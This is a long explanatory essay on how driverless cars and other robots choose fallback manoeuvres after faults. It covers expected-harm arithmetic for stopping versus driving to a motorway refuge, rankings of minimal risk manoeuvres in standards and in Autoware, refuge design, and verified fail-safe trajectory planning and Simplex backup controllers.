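The Office of Rail and Road, the regulator that oversees National Highways, publishes figures on how quickly radar detects stopped vehicles. Its *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026) describes tests on all 25 motorway schemes without a shoulder. Testers compared 24 hours of camera footage from each scheme with the radar's alerts. The footage showed 926 stops, and the radar detected 786 of them (85%), taking 16.2 seconds on average.

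An alert automatically sets a sign warning of an obstruction, and an operator then checks the cameras. According to National Highways, the median time to set speed signs in 2023 was typically between two and two and a half minutes. Traffic officers took an average of 8 minutes 38 seconds to reach a stopped vehicle in December 2025.

If its data connection still works, a driverless car can report its own stop at once, without depending on the radar. The danger continues after an officer arrives, so T in the formula runs until the lane is closed to traffic or the car is out of it.

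The stocktake's figures also imply a risk of roughly one death or serious injury per thousand recorded stops in live lanes, both on conventional motorways and on those without a permanent shoulder. Its rates for 2018 to 2022 imply about 200 deaths and serious injuries in collisions with stopped vehicles on conventional motorways, against roughly 150,000 recorded live-lane stops. For motorways without a permanent shoulder, including those that open the shoulder to traffic only at busy times, they imply about 80 against roughly 110,000.

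The true rate is probably lower, because many stops go unrecorded, especially on roads without radar, and some of the collisions may have involved vehicles outside a live lane. If a typical stop lasts ten minutes, one collision per thousand stops is one per 10,000 minutes stopped. The ten minutes is a guess, but we can still use the result to check whether an input to the formula is in a plausible range.

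### A car 800 metres from a refuge

Suppose a sensor fails on a driverless car in the left-hand lane of an English motorway without a hard shoulder. The next emergency area is 800 metres ahead. This is a realistic distance, since the AA gives the usual spacing as about three-quarters of a mile, or 1.2 kilometres. At 30 kilometres per hour, the car would reach the emergency area in 96 seconds.

| Input | Illustrative value | Where the value comes from |
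|---|---|---|
| p, chance per minute that another vehicle hits the stopped car | 0.02% | Chosen so that p × s is close to the rough estimate from English data |
| s, deaths and serious injuries per collision with the stopped car | 0.6 | English rates for stopped vehicles |
| b, harm per minute to people the car blocks | 3 per 100,000 stops | Assumption |
| q, chance of a crash on the way to the refuge | 0.3% | Assumption |
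| r, deaths and serious injuries per crash on the way | 0.25 | Close to English rates for moving vehicles |

Suppose 100,000 cars have the same fault in the same place. If they all stop, other vehicles hit 20 of them each minute, causing 12 deaths and serious injuries. Blocking the road causes another 3, for a total of 15 per minute of waiting. If they all drive on, 300 crash, causing 75 deaths and serious injuries. Stopping causes that much harm in five minutes, so driving on is safer if the wait will be longer.

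If an officer takes the average 8 minutes 38 seconds to arrive, stopping would cause about 130 deaths and serious injuries and driving on would cause 75. The car should therefore continue unless the chance of a crash on the way is higher than about 0.5%. A designer may find this threshold more useful than the waiting time because it gives a target for testing, which is that the car, with this sensor disabled, should cover 800 metres with fewer than one crash in about 190 attempts. A crash rate just below that limit would be terrible by ordinary driving standards but would still cause less harm than stopping in the lane.

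The answer depends on how severe the crashes are. The value of 0.25 comes from collisions in which all the vehicles were moving, often at similar speeds, but a car doing 30 kilometres per hour among traffic doing 110 is almost like a stopped car. If a crash on the way were as severe as one with a stopped car, r would be 0.6, driving on would cause 180 deaths and serious injuries, and the break-even wait would rise to 12 minutes. In that case, the car should stop and wait for the officer. Driving faster would narrow the speed gap but also demand more of the remaining sensors.

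It also matters which sensor has failed. A car already in the left-hand lane may hardly need its right-facing sensor. A car in the right-hand lane that had lost its view to the left would have to cross several lanes without seeing properly. Raising q from 0.3% to 3% for that case increases the break-even wait from five minutes to 50.

The formula assumes that every minute of waiting is equally dangerous, which is probably not true, because at first approaching drivers have no warning and no red X. Suppose the harm from stopping is 30 per minute for the first two minutes and 10 per minute afterwards. The total over ten minutes is 140, close to the 150 of the simpler version, but it passes 75 after only three and a half minutes. If most of the danger comes before anyone could arrive, fast help does less good than the formula suggests. The harm from blocking may instead grow over time as the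 queue lengthens.

Designers also have to decide whether harm counts less when someone else is blamed for it. A company may prefer a stop because a driver who runs into a stationary car usually gets the blame, whereas the company would be blamed for a crash on the way to the refuge. The formula rightly gives harm the same weight in both cases.

### When the probabilities are unknown

The comparison so far has used a single number for the chance of a crash on the way. In practice, the car may detect that a sensor has failed without being able to identify the cause. The fault may be confined to that sensor or come from a power supply shared with other equipment.

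Suppose the chance of a crash over the 800 metres is 0.1% if the fault is confined and 1% if it is wider. For every 100,000 cars, driving on would then cause 25 deaths and serious injuries in the first case and 250 in the second. Stopping and waiting ten minutes would cause 150 in either case.

| Response | Fault confined to one sensor | Fault affects other equipment | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
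|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane for ten minutes | 150 | 150 | 150 | 125 |
| Drive on slowly | 25 | 250 | 250 | 100 |

Under the worst-case rule, a designer compares the worst outcome of each response and chooses the less harmful one. The car should stop, because the worst outcome is 150 if it stops and 250 if it continues.

The minimax-regret rule gives the opposite answer. Regret is the extra harm from not having known the facts. If the car stops and the fault turns out to be confined, it has caused a harm of 150 when it could have caused 25, so the regret is 125. If it drives on and the fault turns out to be wider, the regret is 250 minus 150, or 100. The rule is to minimise the largest regret, so the car should drive on.

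To use expected harm, the designer needs a probability that the fault is wider. Driving on has the lower expected harm if that probability is below about 56%, and stopping does above that. If the probability is two in nine (about 22%), the average chance of a crash is 0.3%, as in the earlier example, and the car should drive on. If it is 60%, the car should stop, even though the regret rule still favours driving.

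Expected harm seems the best of the three rules wherever there is any evidence about the fault. The designer only needs good reason to place the probability above or below 56%. If workshop records show that the shared power supply causes one in ten of this sensor's failures, the designer can decide, and the decision would be the same if the true share were three in ten.

The usual argument for the worst-case rule is that it does not rely on probabilities that a company might be tempted to skew in its own favour. That is a serious advantage when a regulator has to judge the company's work. But the result depends heavily on which bad cases the designer lists. The table assumes that help comes in ten minutes. If the designer adds a possible 20-minute wait, the worst outcome of stopping becomes 300 and the rule favours driving on. Waits can be far longer, as they were in Wuhan. A designer who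 treats faults as uncertain but help as reliable will almost always get a stop from this rule.

Minimax regret counts the harm of both stopping and continuing, so it is less biased towards the response with the more familiar dangers. Its weakness is that the ranking of two responses can depend on a third. Suppose the designer adds a response that would cause only 80 deaths and serious injuries if the fault is wider. The largest regret of driving on rises from 100 to 170, while the largest regret of stopping stays at 125. Stopping now ranks above driving on, although the harm from each is unchanged. The rule is still useful as a check when there is almost no evidence, because a large regret shows where better information would help most.

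### Buying time

The car can also respond in a way the table doesn't include, by slowing to walking pace with its hazard lights on, spending 20 seconds comparing what its remaining sensors detect, and then driving on or stopping. If those 20 seconds are as dangerous as standing still, they would cause 5 deaths or serious injuries per 100,000 cars.

Suppose the check identifies the type of fault correctly nine times in ten. When the fault is confined, most cars drive on and a tenth stop unnecessarily, so the total harm is 42.5, including the harm from the check itself. When the fault is wider, most cars stop and a tenth wrongly drive on, so the total is 165. The largest regret falls to 17.5, far below that of either immediate choice. The check also has the lowest expected harm if the probability of a wider fault is between about 17% and 88%.

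Under the worst-case rule, the car should still stop at once, because the worst-case harm is 150 if it does and 165 if it does not. Stopping at once avoids 15 in extra harm if the fault is wider, but adds more than 100 if the fault is confined. This seems a poor trade-off unless a wider fault is very likely.

Delaying the decision helps only if the car gets useful information soon enough. If the chance of a wider fault is one in two, a check of this quality justifies a delay of up to about two and a half minutes. If the chance is two in nine, it justifies only about 40 seconds, because driving on was already a fairly good choice. A car that waits in the lane for a remote assistant to look at its cameras could easily exceed either limit.

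The check works because slowing down leaves both other responses available. This suggests that when the estimates are too uncertain to show which of two responses is safer, the designer should prefer the one the robot can still change if it learns more. For each response, the designer should ask what the robot could do next, how long it would have to do it, and what harm that might cause.

By this measure, stopping in a live lane is less cautious than it looks. A car rolling slowly towards a refuge can stop at any moment, but a stationary car may need a person's permission to move again and must then pull away in front of motorway-speed traffic. If the car has also cut power to its computers, it may not be able to move at all.

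Reversibility should not outweigh a clear difference in expected harm, though, and moving is not always the reversible option. A car that creeps forward can usually stop again, but if someone is trapped underneath, moving even one metre may cause irreversible injury.

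## Ranking the fallback options

A car with a failing sensor has no time to work out casualties per minute for every possible response. The designer has to make that comparison beforehand and turn it into a short ranked list, with a check on whether the car can still carry out each option. The check matters because the safest places to stop are usually the hardest for a damaged car to reach.

### What each response requires

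A road vehicle has roughly eight responses. The times below are for a car travelling at 110 kilometres per hour that brakes at 3 metres per second squared and stops in about 10 seconds and 155 metres. The longer times are rough estimates.

| Response | Steering | Sensing | Braking | Power must last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | None | None, though a view ahead helps | One firm application | 10 seconds |
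| Stop in lane | Small corrections | Lane edges and the road ahead | One controlled application | 10 seconds |
| Stop in an adjacent lane | One lane change | Also beside and behind, on that side | One controlled application | 15 seconds |
| Shoulder | One or more lane changes, then a narrow strip | Also the shoulder's width and anything standing on it | One controlled application | 20 to 30 seconds |
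| Next exit | Bends and junctions | All round, plus a position on the map | Repeated | Several minutes |
| Parking place | Tight turns at low speed | All round, including people close to the car | Repeated and precise | Several minutes |
| Slow continuation | As in normal driving | All round, at shorter range | Repeated | The rest of the trip |
| Return to depot | As in normal driving | All round, on every road along the way | Repeated | Tens of minutes |

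Stopping in an adjacent lane can help a car in the middle of a motorway that can manage only one lane change. In the lane nearest the edge, passengers can at least get out on one side without crossing traffic.

Slow continuation works because braking distance falls with the square of the speed. A car that needs 155 metres to brake from 110 kilometres per hour needs only about 12 metres from 30 kilometres per hour. A car that can detect obstacles only 40 metres ahead is therefore unsafe at motorway speed but may still be able to drive slowly to an exit.

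*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) models which faults leave a car fit to continue. The initial policy let the car drive on with reduced performance after a sensor, computer or power path failed, but required it to stop after a steering or braking fault. Under this policy, the modelled car passed every check of its overall abilities but failed six checks of what it could detect in a particular direction. The worst shortfall was in measuring the speed of vehicles ahead when radar failed in fog. The design became acceptable when the policy required the car to stop after a camera, lidar or radar failure.

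Ferreira and Fallahi invented their input numbers to demonstrate the method, so the results do not show what a real car can do. A designer can still borrow the directional check, because an overall figure such as "sensing at 70%" is a poor basis for choosing a manoeuvre if the missing 30% is on the side the car has to move towards.

### What to rank

*Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) divides minimal risk manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. It gives minimum requirements and test procedures only for the two simplest, the straight stop (type 1) and the in-lane stop (type 2). The shoulder stop (type 3) belongs to Part 2, which is still a committee draft. The finished requirements therefore cover only manoeuvres that leave the car in traffic.

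Under ISO 23793-1, the aim is to stop in the safest way the car can, which may not be the quickest. The car may break traffic rules to do so and may change from one type of stopping manoeuvre to another. But once a manoeuvre has begun, the automated driving system (ADS) cannot return to normal driving by itself. The standard also reserves these manoeuvres for an ADS that can no longer perform the driving task, so slow continuation and a return to the depot fall outside its classification. If slowing down for 20 seconds might resolve a suspected fault, the car should do that before it starts a manoeuvre.

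ISO leaves out the decision to start a manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible causes. An industry group had already tried to list some of them. Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) prefers that the car leave the driving lane and park, provided it can still steer, brake, accelerate and detect what is around it. The document then lists conditions in which a "stop-in-path" is the better or the only choice:

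- stop-and-go traffic that would keep the car from the roadside until its reserve power ran out
- a broken axle, a steering or braking part that does not obey commands, or several sensors that contradict one another
- the loss of several sensors at once, for example to a swarm of insects, or a cyberattack with no known countermeasure
- crash damage, a whiteout, a flood or a blocked road with no usable shoulder

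The consortium treats a passenger's emergency stop separately, since the car itself may be working properly. Its list helps designers find cases they have forgotten, but it mixes preferable stops with unavoidable ones. It also lacks criteria for when a car should give up trying to park, which the consortium asked standards developers to work out.

Bryant Walker Smith's first proposal, in his post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, was to rank the stopping places. His examples range from stopping on the spot to stopping in front of a hospital emergency department, with an active lane, a narrow shoulder, a wide shoulder and a parking lot in between. The order depends on who is in the car, since an empty parking lot may be one of the worst places to stop if a passenger is having a heart attack.

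*Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles*, by García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues, reports BSI's ranking of places for a vehicle to stop. From lowest to highest risk, they are a designated parking area, a lay-by, a hard shoulder, a soft shoulder, a side road, a bus or cycle lane, and a traffic lane that the vehicle blocks completely. Weather, traffic, passengers and cargo can change the risk.

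BSI's *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles* (2025) rates the manoeuvre and the stopping place separately. The designer then looks for the pair with the lowest overall risk, given the event that caused the stop. If designers ranked only the stopping places, a car that had lost some of its sensing might cross three lanes to reach a lay-by. The expected-harm formula contains the same trade-off between the risk of driving to a stopping place and the risk of waiting there.

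Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, explain why an automated car needs a hierarchy of stopping conditions. A company's safety argument covers the car only within its operating limits, so the car needs a strategy for never driving outside them. One such strategy is to stop in a minimal risk condition (MRC). The car needs several MRCs because different faults leave it able to reach different ones.

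*A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) summarises their test of whether a condition is acceptable in three parts: the risk of the position, how often the car ends up there, and how quickly it recovers. The last two can outweigh the first. Suppose that each minute of waiting in a lane causes 15 deaths and serious injuries per 100,000 stops, and that a lane stop lasts ten minutes and happens once in a million kilometres. A shoulder stop causes a twentieth of that harm per minute, but lasts an hour and happens once in 10,000 kilometres. The shoulder stops would then cause 30 times as much harm per kilometre driven.

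Smith's second proposal, the "expected" condition, sets a minimum standard for a ranked list, normally a stop outside the active lanes. It makes the human driver responsible for meeting that standard at Level 3 and the ADS responsible at Level 4. A company cannot lower the standard by leaving out a backup power supply.

### A decision table

The table below groups the car's fallback responses by what still works and where the car is. Each cell lists responses in order of preference, and the car takes the first one it has enough time and power to finish.

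| What still works | Motorway with hard shoulder | Motorway without hard shoulder | City street | Level crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, but a spare computer or power supply has gone | Parking place off the next exit; shoulder; lane | Parking place off the next exit; emergency area; lane | Parking place; kerb; lane | Drive clear, then use the column for the road beyond |
| Steering, brakes, and a view ahead and towards the refuge | Shoulder; lane | Emergency area; lane | Kerb; lane | Drive clear, then use the column for the road beyond |
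| Steering, brakes and a view ahead only | Lane, where drivers behind have a long view of the car | Lane, where drivers behind have a long view of the car | Lane, clear of junctions | Drive clear, then stop in lane |
| Brakes only | Straight stop | Straight stop | Straight stop | Roll clear if possible, then straight stop |

Suppose the power supply for the computers, steering and sensors fails on a motorway without a hard shoulder, and a backup takes over that will last three minutes. The car is in the left-hand lane and can still drive normally, so it belongs in the top row. At 110 kilometres per hour, it would take 2 minutes 44 seconds to reach the next exit, 5 kilometres away. The remaining 16 seconds are not enough to slow down, leave the motorway and park, so the car moves on to the second entry. An emergency area 800 metres ahead is about half a minute away, including braking.

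This car should not slow down early, because its sensors work and a lower speed would only use up the backup and make it an obstacle. The car with the failed sensor, which took 96 seconds to reach a refuge, had a reason to drive slowly. Using "proceed slowly to refuge" for every fault would therefore be wrong for one of these cars.

If the steering motor fails on a city street at 48 kilometres per hour, only the bottom row of the table applies, and the car makes a straight stop. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, it travels 30 metres, which may be fine on a straight road but on a bend could take it into oncoming traffic or onto the pavement. Braking twice as hard halves the distance, but it could injure unbelted passengers or cause the vehicle behind to hit the car. The table gives the right manoeuvre here, but the car also needs a rule for how hard to brake.

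### How software switches to a fallback

The *Fail-safe* documentation for Autoware, open-source software for driverless vehicles, describes one way to carry out such a choice. In normal operation, a gate passes on the commands of the ordinary driving software. When Autoware detects an abnormality, its fail-safe module chooses a manoeuvre to suit the problem and switches the gate to that manoeuvre's commands.

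The fallback state then changes from "none" to "operating" when a manoeuvre begins, and ends at "succeeded" or "failed". If one manoeuvre fails, Autoware generally tries another. The three original choices are a comfortable stop, an emergency stop with maximum braking, and pulling over. A comfortable stop can turn into an emergency stop, but not the other way round. Since version 1.9.0, developers refer to manoeuvres by identifiers from a list they can extend, instead of by these fixed names.

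Other programs can also request a fallback, and each request includes a user name so that Autoware can tell them apart. A program can leave the choice of manoeuvre to Autoware. If Autoware has detected an abnormality of its own, it may be unable to follow the request.

Anyone who adapts this design should check which module runs each manoeuvre. Autoware implements some manoeuvres as independent modules and others as a mode of an ordinary driving module. If pulling over depends on the ordinary planning software, a fault in that software disables both normal driving and the preferred fallback.

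Autoware defines the "succeeded" state to mean that the vehicle is in a safe condition, but the state does not include where the vehicle stopped, so a comfortable stop in the middle lane of a motorway could count as a success. Developers could avoid this by recording the stopping place alongside the state and comparing it with Smith's expected condition.

### When a second fault arrives

If the car with the failed power supply starts in the middle lane instead, its left-facing sensor could fail when it is halfway across the lane marking, moving left towards the emergency area. The table has no row for a car with both failures. A cautious designer might use the worse of the two single-failure rows, which calls for a stop in the lane, but the car is now in two lanes and would block both.

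Choosing a better response requires details that the table leaves out. A lane change takes about four seconds, so the car needs two more seconds to finish. If the nearest vehicle in the left-hand lane was 50 metres behind and travelling 30 kilometres per hour faster when the sensor failed, it will gain only 17 metres in that time, so the car can finish the lane change using what it last detected. If the sensor had failed before the car reached the lane marking, the car should have stayed in the middle lane.

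The two faults may also have the same cause. If the backup supply is failing too, more sensors may drop out and the car may have only seconds of steering left. Software that treated the second fault as unrelated would still plan for three minutes of power.

Autoware's one-way rule keeps a car from switching back and forth between manoeuvres, but harder braking is not always the safer next step. An emergency stop halfway through a pull-over would leave the car across two lanes.

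Adding rows won't solve the problem, because eight kinds of fault make 56 ordered pairs, even before the designer considers how far the manoeuvre has got. It is more practical for the software to recalculate several times a second which manoeuvres the car can still finish, and to use the ranking only to choose among those. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium also requires, at minimum, that the car be able to make a controlled stop at every point during fallback and then stay put without power.

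Once the car has stopped, it can stay there, limp to a better place or rejoin traffic. Kröger and Brettin (2026) compare these options in *Automated vehicles*. They see a strong case for moving a car out of a motorway lane, but warn that this could make things worse if the remote operator loses the connection halfway, the faulty car swerves into the next lane, or its movement confuses drivers who expect it to stay still.

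### Moving the refuge closer

Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should stay away from places where every fallback option is bad, even if it can drive there well when nothing is wrong. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) applies a similar idea to remotely driven vehicles, defining their operating limits by whether they can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre.

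The alternative is to change the road by adding safer places to stop. García and colleagues compare the hard shoulder with two kinds of refuge. An emergency refuge lane is a row of parking bays beyond the hard shoulder. A "safe harbour" is a small car park in the unused land between the ramps of a motorway junction, ideally behind a barrier. Of the three, the hard shoulder is the riskiest place to stop but the easiest to reach, while the safe harbour is the safest but the hardest to reach.

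To find out how long each bay must be, the researchers had drivers in three ordinary cars pull in ahead of a parked car, ten times each at 10, 20 and 30 kilometres per hour. They recommend at least 13 metres per bay, plus a taper of at least 8 metres at each end of the lane. A refuge lane for five cars would be at least 81 metres long, plus room for a tow truck. Cars would also need space on the shoulder beforehand to slow to 30 kilometres per hour. Slowing from 110 takes about 125 metres at the braking rate the study uses for junction ramps.

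Thirteen metres seems tight, because the average length needed at 30 kilometres per hour was between 12.4 and 12.9 metres, depending on the car. If the runs were normally distributed, about a third of those in the two shorter cars, and over 40% of those in the longest, would have needed more than 13 metres. These were also undamaged cars with human drivers, and García and colleagues accept that a car with extensive sensor failures may need more room.

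The capacity of a safe harbour depends mainly on the distance between the exit and entrance ramps. The study's formula gives 30 spaces when the ramps are 150 metres apart and the curves have a radius of 50 metres, but only 12 when the radius is 100 metres. With the ramps 250 metres apart and a 50-metre radius, it gives 100 spaces. Many design standards do not allow an extra entrance along a ramp, so road authorities would have to change their rules as well as build the car parks.

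García and colleagues set no maximum distance between refuges and leave road authorities to balance the danger of stopping beside traffic against that of a long drive in a damaged car. In the earlier English example, if the chance of a crash grows in proportion to distance, the car could crawl roughly 1.4 kilometres before driving on became as harmful as waiting in the lane for a traffic officer. English emergency areas are usually 1.2 kilometres apart, which is just within that limit even for a car that has only just passed one.

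But if the next area is full, the car may have to travel 2.4 kilometres, well over the limit. Several bays in one place would make this less likely, but García's refuge lane needs a wide, continuous hard shoulder, which the English motorways that most need refuges lack. Coll-Perales, Schulte-Tigges and colleagues (2021), in *Prototyping and Evaluation of Infrastructure-assisted Transition of Control for Cooperative Automated Vehicles*, tested roadside equipment that sends cars the locations of safe stopping places. If it also tracked which bays were free, a car on these motorways could decide, before passing the last good stopping place, whether to stop or continue slowly.

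An operator can get a similar benefit without building anything by choosing a different route, but extra distance adds risk. Suppose a route includes 3 kilometres of bridge from which a faulty car could not reach a refuge, and a car develops such a fault once every 100,000 kilometres. In the English example, waiting in the lane for an officer causes about 130 deaths and serious injuries per 100,000 faults, while driving 800 metres to a refuge causes 75. Avoiding the bridge would prevent about 1.7 deaths and serious injuries per hundred million trips.

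Each extra kilometre of detour would add about 1.6, half from ordinary crashes at English motorway rates and half from faults along the way. A detour of much more than a kilometre would do more harm than the bridge. But if help took an hour to reach a car on the bridge, a detour of up to about 16 kilometres would be worthwhile.

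## Keeping a safe fallback within reach

A ranked list of fallbacks helps only while the robot can still carry out at least one of them. A car can lose every safe option before any part fails, for example by following a queue onto a level crossing or getting too close to a wall to stop in time. Planning software can prevent this by checking, several times a second, that the next movement will leave at least one safe fallback available.

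### States with no way out

*Inevitable collision states*, the paper that introduced the term, defines such a state as one in which the robot will eventually hit something whatever path it takes. The collision may still be seconds away. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of a planning textbook, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 kilometres per hour two metres from a large wall. The region of such states grows rapidly with speed, as braking distance does.

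A fault can suddenly enlarge the region. A car doing 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour), 30 metres from a stationary lorry, can normally stop in less than 19 metres by braking at 6 metres per second squared (m/s²). If a fault halves its braking, it needs 37.5 metres and will hit the lorry unless it can steer around it. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), points out that a fallback cannot prevent a failure if the car detects the problem only after entering such a state. The car therefore has to keep enough distance to stop with the braking it would have after a fault.

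A complete safety guarantee is impossible because any other road user could drive into the robot. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* uses a weaker standard, passive safety, under which the robot must be at rest when any collision happens. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* also concludes that permanent safety is generally unattainable among moving obstacles, although it achieves this in two special cases.

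Passive safety requires only that a robot not be moving when a collision happens, which is a poor standard for a robot that shares a road. A delivery robot that halts in front of a cyclist meets it. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, warn that a passively safe robot can still "stop in unsafe places" and leave others no way to avoid it. They adopt a stricter standard from Maček, Vasquez and colleagues (2009), in *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios*. This standard, passive friendly safety, also requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop.

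Leaving out the robot's own reaction time, the distances that Mitsch and colleagues require are:

passive safety: distance > v² ÷ 2b + V × v ÷ b

passive friendly safety: distance > v² ÷ 2b + V × v ÷ b + V × t + V² ÷ 2B

The robot's speed is v and its braking rate is b. The other party travels at up to V, reacts within time t and brakes at a rate of at least B. The first two terms are the robot's stopping distance and the distance the other party could travel while the robot stops. The extra terms in the second formula are the other party's stopping distance.

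A delivery robot that moves at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 1.5 m/s² needs 6.75 metres between itself and a cyclist approaching at 6 m/s to meet the passive safety standard. Passive friendly safety requires 18.75 metres if the cyclist takes a second to react and brakes at 3 m/s². Only passive friendly safety accounts for the cyclist's reactions and brakes, and therefore for how the robot's stopping affects other people.

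Mitsch and colleagues proved with a theorem prover that robots following these rules meet the corresponding standard for any values of the symbols. The proof doesn't show whether real cyclists brake at 3 m/s².

### Braking with a driver behind

The ranked list of fallbacks did not specify how hard a car should brake. For example, a car might be travelling at 15 m/s with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s².

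| | Front car brakes at 6 m/s² | Front car brakes at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Front car's stopping distance | 15² ÷ 12 = 18.75 m | 15² ÷ 8 = 28.1 m |
| Room for the driver behind | 20 + 18.75 = 38.75 m | 20 + 28.1 = 48.1 m |
| Distance the driver behind needs | 15 × 1.5 + 15² ÷ 12 = 41.25 m | 41.25 m |
| Result | Collision | Stops 6.9 m short |

In the first case, the driver behind needs 2.5 metres more room to stop and hits the front car at about 20 kilometres per hour. The front car has been stationary for about half a second by then, so it satisfies passive safety but not passive friendly safety. If the front car brakes at 4 m/s² instead, it avoids the collision but needs about 9 metres more clear road ahead. If it brakes harder than about 5.3 m/s², the driver behind cannot stop in time.

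The gentler stop is right only if the extra metres it needs are clear. If a child is standing 20 metres ahead, the car has to brake at more than 5.6 m/s², even though this means a low-speed collision from behind. Ideally, it should stop a little short of the child in case the impact pushes it forward.

A better solution is to avoid having to choose. When both cars start at the same speed and brake equally hard, they need the same distance to stop, so the gap only has to exceed the distance the driver behind covers while reacting. A gap of 20 metres is enough below 13.3 metres per second, or 48 kilometres per hour. The front car could slow gently to below that speed when somebody follows too closely, or leave more space ahead so that it never needs to brake so hard.

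The front car can measure the gap behind it and the speed of the car following, but not the following driver's reaction time. If that driver is looking at a phone and takes 2.5 seconds to react, even braking at 4 m/s² leads to a collision, and the limit falls to about 3.1 m/s². A designer should therefore assume a slow reaction time whenever there is enough road ahead for the gentler braking it requires.

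### Fail-safe trajectory planning

A car can apply this kind of check to its whole path. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe a method that keeps an emergency path ready at all times. It runs alongside the ordinary planning software and repeats the following steps in each planning cycle:

1. The ordinary planner proposes an intended path, based on what other road users will most likely do.
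2. A separate program calculates every place that each of them could legally reach, moment by moment.
3. The software finds the last point on the intended path from which the car could still escape all of those possible movements.
4. From that point, it plans an emergency path. It tries braking first and, if that isn't enough, swerving into the next lane. The path must end in a state from which the car can stay safe indefinitely.
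5. If the software finds such a path, the car may follow the intended path as far as the escape point. If not, the car continues with the last plan that passed the check, including its emergency ending.

The safety argument works by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which Pek and Althoff treat as safe, and moves off only once it has a verified plan. In each cycle after that, the car either gets a new verified plan or keeps following the old one. If the danger passes while the car is following an emergency path, it can verify a new intended path and return to normal driving.

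The method requires the intended path to be safe against every legal movement of other vehicles only up to the escape point. Beyond that, only the short emergency path has to be safe in the worst case. Applying the same test to a longer intended path might make driving impossible, because within ten seconds a nearby car could be almost anywhere on the road.

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one, they replaced the ordinary planner with one that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. The BMW accelerated towards a foam car, and the emergency path brought it to a stop directly in front of the obstacle. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. Each check took less than 40 milliseconds.

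They also recorded four ordinary drives of 17 kilometres near Munich and checked afterwards how often the method would have overridden the human driver. On the drive with the most interventions, it failed to verify 101 of 6,157 situations (1.64%), or about 23 seconds of a 23-minute drive. Pek and Althoff judged 47 of these interventions justified, most often because the driver was too close to the vehicle in front. Of the other 54, 33 occurred because the software lacked the right-of-way rules, and 14 because the program that calculates emergency paths failed to find one.

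Most of the unjustified interventions therefore had causes that engineers could fix. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. But the drive covered one route on one afternoon, and the interventions happened only in the analysis, so nobody behind the car had to respond to the extra braking.

### The driver whom the method leaves out

When the car stays in its lane, Pek and Althoff's method does not check whether the emergency path leaves room for the vehicle behind, because traffic rules require the following driver to keep a safe distance. In the earlier braking example, the method would accept a stop at 6 m/s² even though it ends in a collision.

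In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) aim for "legal safety", which means the automated car must never cause an accident as long as everyone else obeys the traffic rules. In tests on recorded urban traffic, their car executed only safe paths, even with a planner that did not take other road users into account.

Engineers can prove that a car meets the standard of legal safety, and no car could leave its parking space without some assumption about how other people will behave. But legal safety only determines who is to blame for a collision, and Zheng and colleagues warn that an emergency manoeuvre may itself cause one when other drivers break the rules.

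The method could take the driver behind into account with little change, since it already does so for lane changes. Among the emergency paths that are safe for everyone ahead, it should choose the one that gives the driver behind the most room. Making safety for the driver behind a strict requirement would be a mistake, because a tailgater could then leave the car with no acceptable emergency path.

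More recent planners extend the method to people the car cannot see, such as someone behind a parked lorry. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), the car follows a "hopeful" path only if, one step later, it would still have a fallback that is safe wherever other road users could be by then. Otherwise, it takes the fallback from the previous step. The safety guarantee assumes that the car starts with a safe fallback and that its predictions cover everything others might do. But the predictions are based on traffic rules, so they may miss a cyclist riding the wrong way.

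*SanDRA* (2025) uses a large language model to make driving decisions, with a verified fail-safe path computed in parallel. This is possible because the check does not depend on how the planner chose its path, as the experiment with the bad planner showed. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) plans for cases where the planner does not finish in time. The car can then use the latest safe path from the unfinished calculation, a safe part of the previous path, or a separate stopping path.

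These methods mostly check whether the car can escape once something has happened. Zheng and colleagues distinguish this reactive approach from a proactive one, in which the car plans for several possible futures before it is clear which will occur. If a car ahead may or may not cut in, the planner calculates a path for each case, with the same beginning for both. The car follows this shared part until its sensors show what the other driver is doing. Slowing down to examine a suspected fault works the same way. Zheng and colleagues found that engineers mostly handle internal faults reactively but increasingly plan ahead for other people's behaviour.

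### Handing control to a simpler system

Nobody can fully verify the software that drives a modern robot, especially if it includes neural networks. Runtime assurance avoids this problem by verifying a simpler part of the system. In the Simplex architecture, its classic form, a complex controller normally runs the robot, a simple verified controller serves as the backup, and a decision module chooses between them. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that an identical copy of the complex controller would be a poor backup because it could share the same design faults.

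In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module determines when to switch controllers by predicting where the complex controller's next command will take the robot. If the simple controller could no longer recover from there, the module switches to the simple controller before the robot carries out the command.

For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second, whose simple controller can only brake in a straight line at 4 m/s², needs 28.1 metres to stop. If the module checks every tenth of a second, the car moves 1.5 metres between checks, so the module must switch once an obstacle is less than 29.6 metres ahead. If a wet road limits braking to 3 m/s², the car needs 37.5 metres, and it would hit the obstacle at roughly 25 kilometres per hour even though the module switched as designed.

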